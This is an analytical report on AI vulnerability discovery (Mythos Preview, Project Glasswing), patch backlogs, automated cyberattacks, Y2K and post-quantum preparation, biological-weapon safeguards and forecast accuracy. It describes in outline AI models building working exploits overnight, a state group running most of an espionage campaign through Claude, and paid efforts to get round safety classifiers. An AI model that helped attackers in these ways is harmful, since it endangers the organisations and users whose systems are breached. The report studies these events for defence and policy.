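These forecasts give probabilities and dates, but several are too vague to score because the NCSC did not define how much "more vulnerable" a critical system had to become. They also mainly concern what attackers would do, so a hospital reading them would have learned that it should patch faster, but not that the number of patches might double or triple within a year. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

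### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview's ability to hack came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from specific training by Anthropic, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack in the morning. In another test, the model found a 27-year-old weakness in the OpenBSD operating system.

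On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public yet. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations that build or run important software, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws before other developers had similar models. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. The credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but they don't give volunteers more time to review the patches.

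The security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play". He pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced some of the findings with older, cheaper public models, though he accepted that finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it. The partners' results still suggest that the model was a real advance. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

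Financial authorities reacted within days. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting, probably on April 7. Sullivan & Cromwell gives that date and cites press reports from April 8 and 9, though some accounts say April 10. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting, and the Bank of England, the UK Treasury, the NCSC and the financial regulator arranged to brief British banks, insurers and exchanges. On April 15, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said that cyber risk had risen up regulators' rankings "faster than any other category in recent years".

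In May the NCSC told all organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposed decades of old flaws. It advised them to start with systems connected to the internet, automate updates where possible, and accept that some old equipment might no longer be usable, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The 2025 assessment had not warned about this workload. The May warning came about a month after Anthropic's announcement, and replacing old equipment can take years.

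### A database already behind

The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had been falling behind since early 2024. Its analysts add the details that help security teams decide which flaws to fix first. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and by nearly a third more in the first quarter of 2026. In 2025 the analysts completed almost 42,000 entries, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the backlog.

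On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every software flaw it lists. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or defines as critical. It still lists other flaws but does not schedule them for analysis, and it moved its backlog from before March 2026 into the same category. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

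The new rule came eight days after Anthropic's announcement, but the growth of the previous five years caused it. NIST had recognized the problem and made its staff more productive, but in April it said the automated systems it needed were still in development. At the 2025 rate, its analysts would cover only about two-fifths of the entries for 2026.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and sponsors the CVE catalogue, was also in a weak position, having lost about a third of its staff in 2025 during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Lindsey Cerkovnik, a branch chief for vulnerability response, has since left too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that in August she criticized names such as "vulnpocalypse" for making a serious threat sound unsolvable, and counts at least 25 such names.

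Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies and governments depend on. They had little spare time even before 2026, and low-quality bug reports written by AI were already taking up much of it. When Anthropic began sending better reports, several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down so they could design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average.

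Some developers have cut back on reviewing code. Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, announced in November that he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. He said AI-generated submissions had gone from about one a week to "half of what I see in review", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Reviewing these proposed code changes, on top of reports of flaws, added to the work of people who might otherwise have fixed the flaws.

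### A hundred thousand entries

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by November 13. The website CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching.

Specialists had expected far fewer entries. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 59,427 for the year. It raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). FIRST's researchers attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws and saw no broad decline in software quality. The June forecast was too low by at least a third, even though Mythos Preview had by then been public knowledge for two months.

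Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. It fixed more than 1,200 in November, and Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month. These totals show that large companies can write patches much faster than they used to. Their customers then have to install the patches, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found.

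### Reported and fixed

Open-source projects had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 fixed as of May 22, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By late November the company listed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 flaws fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The fixed share rose from 6 to 12 percent in six months, but the list grew by more than six flaws for every one the projects fixed.

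VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 (0.6 percent) were marked fixed. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's data and concluded that it was partly justified and partly based on a misreading. It also noted that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

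Anthropic's records caused some of the confusion. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that in September the company's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that the company would not release details. The November figure of 629 is also Anthropic's own, but it is the best available guide to how many of the reported flaws have patches.

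The quality of the findings is also in dispute. By May, security firms had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were high or critical. Among flaws in the ledger rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. These figures support VulnCheck's point that raw lists need sorting, though the company sells information about vulnerabilities and has an interest in showing this. An exaggerated rating takes up a maintainer's time and may delay work on a worse flaw.

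Anthropic's own staff couldn't keep up with the model either. By October the model had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, but people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service offers free scans to projects that ask for them. This is fairer to volunteers than sending them reports they didn't request, but VulnCheck objects that it leaves more of the checking to the volunteers.

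### Whether to report more slowly

The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down had a good argument. A report doesn't protect anyone if nobody has time to read it, and publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Holding back findings also gives a company time to remove duplicates and false alarms.

But other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, and by November the company had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates. Attackers with similar tools could presumably find some of these flaws too. Glasswing also gave defenders only a short lead. The chairs of two House committees reported that a Chinese open-weight model was almost as good at building attacks by November.

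In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws, instead of the usual 90 days. A maintainer who needs two weeks to write a patch can meet that deadline for one flaw, but perhaps not for twenty that arrive together. The shorter period will probably help most with commercial software, whose makers can assign more staff. It makes sense for volunteers only if Anthropic also supplies tested patches or pays someone to write them.

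### The outages of November

Starting on November 12, Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages within about a week. Stanciuc cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were to blame. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told The Straits Times that emergency patches could cause outages because they change parts of a system that everything else depends on, and organizations install them within hours, often without full testing (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

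The public evidence that patching caused the outages is weaker. The FAA halted flights after workers replaced copper wire with fiber-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). That was an upgrade, not a security patch. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, said that "no one has fully explained anything". Hurried patching probably contributed to some of the outages, but nobody has published enough to show which ones.

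If the explanation is right, it complicates the usual advice to patch faster. Installing an untested patch can take a bank's systems offline, but spending a month testing it can give an attacker time to get in. The bank can reduce both risks by automating its tests and having a quick way to undo a bad update, but it has to set these up before the emergency.

### What attackers gained

Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed by mid-November, or about 1.4 percent. They do not seem to favor flaws found by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent, in the first half of the year. Garrity concluded that for now AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

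Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so a security team can safely leave most of them for later. This is the best argument against treating the surge as a catastrophe. But the share is holding steady while the total grows, so the number of exploited flaws is rising. Google's narrower count of them reached 141 between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Even at that pace, many flaws published this autumn have not been public long enough to show up in the figures.

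The low share also makes sorting more valuable, because a team that fixes the wrong 1 percent gets little protection. The National Vulnerability Database's scores and product lists help teams choose, but NIST cut them back just as the number of flaws doubled. NIST kept them for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which limits the damage, but teams would prefer to have them before the first attack.

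The flood of reports may be easing in places. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its kernel, wrote in November that fixes in one part of the kernel were reportedly arriving faster than new reports. He added that most other areas had not reached that point and that the trend "may" be starting to turn, a more cautious view than in headlines announcing that the worst might be over. If old code contains a limited number of flaws that today's models can find, the reports should eventually fall. But a stronger model could cause another surge, and programmers are adding new code faster than ever.

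### Attacks that run themselves

The NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027, a judgement that has nearly been proved wrong. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. In September, Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test.

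Real attackers have also handed much of their work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organizations in a spying campaign, broken into a few of them, and used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The NCSC's judgement can be read two ways. If it refers to hostile attacks on real networks, it still holds on this evidence, because people remained involved in the best-documented case. If "development" includes a demonstration in a simulation, the judgement was wrong within about a year. The NCSC reasoned that skilled attackers would have to stay involved, but that reason is considerably weaker now that engineers without security training can get a working attack overnight. Still, "unlikely" on the British scale means a chance of about three in ten, so a bank or power company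 that read it as "no" misunderstood the judgement.

### What could have been ready

Defenders can fairly say that the change was abrupt. Models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, and forecasters underestimated progress on such tests. No hospital could have replaced its old machines in that time. Before April 2026, a security chief asking for the budget to handle twice as many patches could have cited only general warnings.

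NIST and its funders had less excuse for being unprepared. The backlog in NIST's vulnerability database had been public since early 2024, and submissions had been rising for years, mostly for reasons other than AI. Maintainers of widely used open-source software were also known to be short of time. Automating the database and paying those maintainers would have been worth the money even if Mythos Preview had never existed, and both would have cost little compared with 1,000 contractors at a single bank.

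On June 10, CISA (2026) responded by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. The deadline depends on whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit it, whether they can automate the attack and whether exploiting it gives them control of the system. Agencies must fix the worst flaws within three days, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). In issuing the directive, CISA explicitly cited AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws.

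At one large agency, 60 percent of flaws could wait for the next system upgrade under the directive, and only 1 percent fell under the three-day limit. That 1 percent is close to the share attackers exploit, so the directive puts effort roughly where it is needed. It does not apply to banks, hospitals or software makers, and it can't help where no patch exists.

### The four dates

- *First specific public warning*: February 2018, in the report by Brundage and colleagues.
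- *First working demonstration*: August 2016, when programs in a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA found and patched flaws without human help. They relied mainly on conventional program analysis. For a language model and widely used software, it was November 2024, when Google announced that its AI agent had found a flaw in the database program SQLite.
- *First documented harm*: February 2026, when attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw that an AI agent had found. The agent was not working for the attackers. The spying campaign that used Claude was discovered in September 2025, but it relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools.
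- *First binding response in force*: June 10, 2026, when CISA issued its directive. Agencies have until December 7 to adopt the new deadlines.

The warning lead was 96 months, and the response lag was four months to the directive or ten to the December deadline. If the spying campaign is counted as the event instead, the lead was 91 months and the lag to the directive was nine.

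## Forecasts that were acted on in time

Institutions have sometimes prepared for a predicted danger from technology before it did much harm. In the 1990s governments and companies repaired computers that could not handle dates after 1999. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption to replace the kinds that a quantum computer could break. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to keep their models from helping with biological weapons, before anyone had shown that the models could give dangerous help. Only the date repairs are finished, and people still disagree about whether they were worth the money.

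### The year 2000 date fault

Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 and get 39. A year later, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Programs that sort records by date or check expiry dates can fail in the same way.

Some Y2K date errors appeared years before 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a record gave her birth year as 88. In mid-1997 Chrysler tested an assembly plant by setting its clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate pay stopped working.

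A known deadline was not enough to get work started on the year 2000 computer problem. In a May 1995 survey of 535 British organizations, 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. The people who understood it mostly did not control the budgets. Only 8 percent of the organizations had fully checked their systems.

Auditors helped to change that. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they might not approve the accounts without proof that critical systems would keep working. Finance directors could not ignore that warning the way they could ignore a memo from the computer department. The US financial regulator reminded companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about the date problem, and took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness.

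The federal government started slowly too. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes what sped up its work. Congressional committees held over 100 hearings in four years, and one House subcommittee graded agencies. The Department of Energy reported that the grades got its senior managers' attention. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work and made each agency head responsible for giving it the highest priority. The share of critical federal systems that were ready rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999. Congress also limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness, because fear of lawsuits had kept them from sharing what they knew.

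Each organization paid for its own Year 2000 repairs, and Congress gave federal agencies $3.35 billion in emergency money. The estimated federal cost rose from $2.3 billion to $8.7 billion in 27 months, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), and agencies postponed many other computer projects to free up staff and money. The United States as a whole spent about $100 billion, and one estimate of worldwide spending was $500 billion.

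Little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The Pentagon lost data from a satellite intelligence system and did not fully restore the system until January 3. A system that warns of dangerous winds near airports failed at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare's contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

### Success or waste

People sometimes mistake a successful precaution for a false alarm. This is called the *preparedness paradox*, and the Y2K date fault is a standard example. In October 2003 the Australian economist John Quiggin looked at 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K. Most referred to an unfounded scare or to the accompanying boom and bust in equipment sales.

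But a quiet outcome doesn't prove that the precaution worked, because nothing would have happened if the danger had been imaginary either. One way to check is to look at people who prepared less. Quiggin did this in *The Y2K scare* (2004) and concluded that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and surveys had found many small American businesses unready. None of them had serious trouble. Quiggin thought most organizations should have fixed faults as they appeared, except in a few critical systems.

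He also argued that the evidence was available in time. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999 and 55 percent during 2000. No critical failures were reported in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs. This argument is weaker than the comparison with Italy, because many critical systems had been repaired by 1999 and their good performance is weak evidence of what would have happened without repairs.

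*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called the spending justified but the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries that started late had worked faster by using other people's tools and experience, that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that many organizations had set their clocks back. Quiggin replied that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too. That is a fair point about Australia, but someone had to develop the tools before others could copy them.

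In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected the Y2K bug to make 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, so the forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. Some of the checking it prompted was absurd. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that a government body on whose board he sat was advised to check even the microwave ovens.

Quiggin persuasively attributes the excess to managers' incentives. A manager who advised waiting would get little credit if nothing happened but could be blamed or sued if something did, while one who spent too much risked almost nothing. The pressure that finally got the critical repairs done also led people to check things that did not matter.

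Nobody has seriously evaluated the spending. A House subcommittee concluded in January 2000 that the federal money was not wasted, but Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) noted that the subcommittee did not really know and probably would not investigate. Leon Kappelman, a professor who had worked on the preparations, told Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the spending was "right on target", but that was a guess, and his involvement gave him a stake in the answer. Quiggin had a stake too, since he had predicted in print that little would happen. The repairs to benefit payments, air traffic control and bank records were probably worth the money, because faults there were real and a long failure would have been very damaging. The case for checking everything else is weak.

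### Encryption that resists quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems that protect most online communication. One such problem is finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to get a very large number, which would take an ordinary computer far too long. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to do this, and nobody knows when someone will.

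An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a capable quantum computer exists, so there is reason to replace the encryption before anyone knows when that will be. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Some data will be exposed if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until the computer exists. For example, if records must stay secret for ten years and the replacement takes nine, a computer that arrives in less than 19 years will expose some of them.

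In December 2016 NIST asked for proposals for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers, and it accepted 69 for the first round. Their designers published the details so that anyone could try to break them. Researchers broke several, including a late candidate, SIKE, which took about an hour on a laptop. In August 2024, almost eight years after the request, NIST published its first three standards. One is for agreeing on secret keys, and two are for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or released a piece of software.

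### The attack on HAWK

NIST issued another call in 2022 for more kinds of digital signatures. One of the candidates, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. The model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

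HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and the private key contains what is needed to undo the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos Preview found one, although the first of the two copies of the model that looked at the idea had dismissed it as unworkable.

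For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to provide their intended security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28, 2026. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

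HAWK was opened to attack before anyone used it, so nobody had to install a patch. The attack did not affect the August 2024 standards either. The same discovery five years later might have forced companies to replace signatures in millions of devices.

The competition depends on people who can check the attacks. The HAWK attack was easy to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a key. Mythos Preview also took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Nobody could run that attack in practice, so two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects academic cryptographers to face the same kind of backlog as the people who repair software.

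### How far the migration has gone

Most of the work of installing the new encryption standards still lies ahead. The US first aimed to move federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035, according to Mondaq. On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed an order with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Agencies must change how those systems agree on keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign data by the end of 2031, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Two days later, the White House budget director issued a memorandum telling agencies how to carry out the order (Vought (2026), *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

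The schedule gives an idea of how little the government has done. According to Encryption Consulting, which sells help with such projects, agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 planning and listing important systems, and 2027 and 2028 on trials and early changes. Most of the priority work on keys comes between 2028 and 2030, and the remaining systems have until 2035. In 2024 the White House estimated that the work would cost about $7.1 billion, not counting national security systems. Agencies have to find that money. They also have a separate list of the kinds of product they should buy only with the new encryption built in.

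Web traffic has moved much faster. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human traffic it handled used quantum-resistant key agreement. A few companies make most browsers and run many of the servers, so they could switch it on through ordinary updates. Digital signatures had hardly changed, because websites, browsers and the organizations that issue certificates all have to change together. Old industrial equipment will probably be even harder to update.

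It is too early to say that this forecast was acted on in time. NIST started early enough to have standards ready before any known quantum computer could break the old encryption, but the migration to them may not finish before such a computer arrives. It is already too late to protect messages that someone has recorded under the old encryption.

### Protections against help with biological weapons

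AI companies faced the risk that a model might one day be able to help someone without much training make a biological weapon, but nobody could say which model would be the first. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required it to add stronger protections whenever a model reached a stated level of capability, rather than on a set date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework took a similar approach that December.

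Anthropic first used the stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but the policy also requires them when the company can't show that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model did not need the protections, but began preparing them because it expected that a later one might (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

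The protections were meant to prevent misuse and theft of the model. Separate AI classifiers checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. To prevent theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. For example, copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second (both invented figures) would take more than 11 days.

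In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse websites and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as though it could, and added monitoring and stricter refusals before release.

Both companies paid for the work themselves. A filter of this kind also inconveniences some users, since it will sometimes block a legitimate question from a biologist.

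Critics object that the companies judge themselves. A company designs the tests, decides whether its model has crossed the threshold and chooses the protections, and it loses sales if it delays a release. In these two cases the companies chose the more cautious answer, but they had the protections ready and could release the products anyway. The cases therefore don't show whether a company would hold back a model that was ready to sell before its protections were ready.

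The companies can also rewrite the commitments. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to stop certain employees from stealing the model's weights. In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 pledge to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections, and removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Such changes may be justified, since the first versions were written with little experience, but a threshold constrains a company less if the company can change it.

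A California law that took effect in January 2026 required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and explain any important change within 30 days. The companies could still decide what the frameworks contained.

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to either company's models, but that is poor evidence that the protections worked. The models may not have been capable enough in 2025 to help an attacker much, or nobody capable may have tried. It is harder to tell whether precautions prevented harm here than it was with the Y2K bug, because there is no equivalent of Italy, which did little to prepare. The closest comparison is open-weight models with weaker protections, but they were also less capable.

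### What the three have in common

| | Year 2000 fault | Quantum-resistant encryption | Biological protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the problem | Agency heads and company executives | NIST for the standards, each agency for its systems | The developer of the model |
| Deadline | January 1, 2000 | 2030, 2031 and 2035 for US agencies | None, but a stated capability |
| Who paid | Each organization, with extra money from Congress for agencies | Agencies and companies | The developer |
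| What forced the work | Auditors, Congress and fear of lawsuits | Presidential orders and purchasing rules | The company's own policy |

In all three cases, someone had a specific task and a date or event that required them to do it. They also mostly had to change systems they controlled. A bank could repair its own software, and Anthropic could put a filter on its own model. By contrast, the FTC's workshop on voice cloning gave nobody a task or a deadline.

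Outside pressure was strongest for the date fault and weakest for the biological protections. That weakness may matter more as the protections become expensive, because companies find their own policies harder to follow when they cost more.

This section includes only cases where people prepared, so it can't show that an owner and a deadline are enough. Europe's standards for high-risk AI had both, and the standards bodies still missed their dates. Project Glasswing had an owner and a large budget, yet it sent volunteers more reports than they could handle. A fair test, which nobody seems to have done, would take every forecast that came with an owner, a deadline and a budget, and count how many led to finished work.

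## How accurate and how usable the forecasts were

From 2022 on, a bank or ministry that wanted to prepare for AI could have looked up forecasts with dates and probabilities. Researchers have since scored several sets of them. The forecasters recorded their estimates in advance, so hindsight bias can't distort them. Most forecasters got the direction of change right but expected it to come more slowly than it did. Nearly all the scored forecasts concern what AI can do, rather than the damage it would cause or how quickly anyone would respond.

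### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The participants answered 172 questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and tried to change each other's minds.

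By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
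| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving an event a 10 percent chance isn't necessarily a mistake if it then happens, since such events should happen one time in ten, but four together are harder to excuse. If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, so this looks more like one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate ones.

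The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. An institution therefore could not have corrected the forecasts by assuming that every technology would arrive earlier than predicted.

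An institution would also have had trouble deciding whom to believe. The experts were less wrong about AI in this tournament, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. In an earlier contest, which the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks gave little reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

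Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Their combined forecasts were more accurate, but still not clearly better than the rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which suit such a rule, so the result doesn't show that it is the best way to forecast AI. But it suggests that an agency without superforecasters could have made reasonable initial forecasts with a spreadsheet.

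### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress about a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analyzed their answers with two partner organizations. Most of the respondents had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about AI's abilities than most experts.

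| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert human's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

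These forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's. They were nearly exact on two benchmarks but too high on SWE-bench. FrontierMath was easier for some people to forecast because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24 percent when they answered.

The largest error was on Cybench, where respondents expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suggested that some had relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its past trend. Others had tried to forecast disclosure as well as capability, and wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The Cybench error also mattered most for anyone planning a defense, because Cybench is the benchmark most closely tied to a specific harm.

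The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a rise for cybersecurity and a 65 percent chance of a rise for models' ability to act on their own, and both ratings rose. The median for a rise to "high" on biological and similar weapons was only 30 percent, but that rise happened too. Nobody could score the question on persuasion, because OpenAI had stopped tracking that risk.

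Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI estimated that with the right one they would still have guessed no more than about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

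### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from many groups with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the forecasts that were too optimistic came mostly from company leaders. Todd thought readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code fits that rule.

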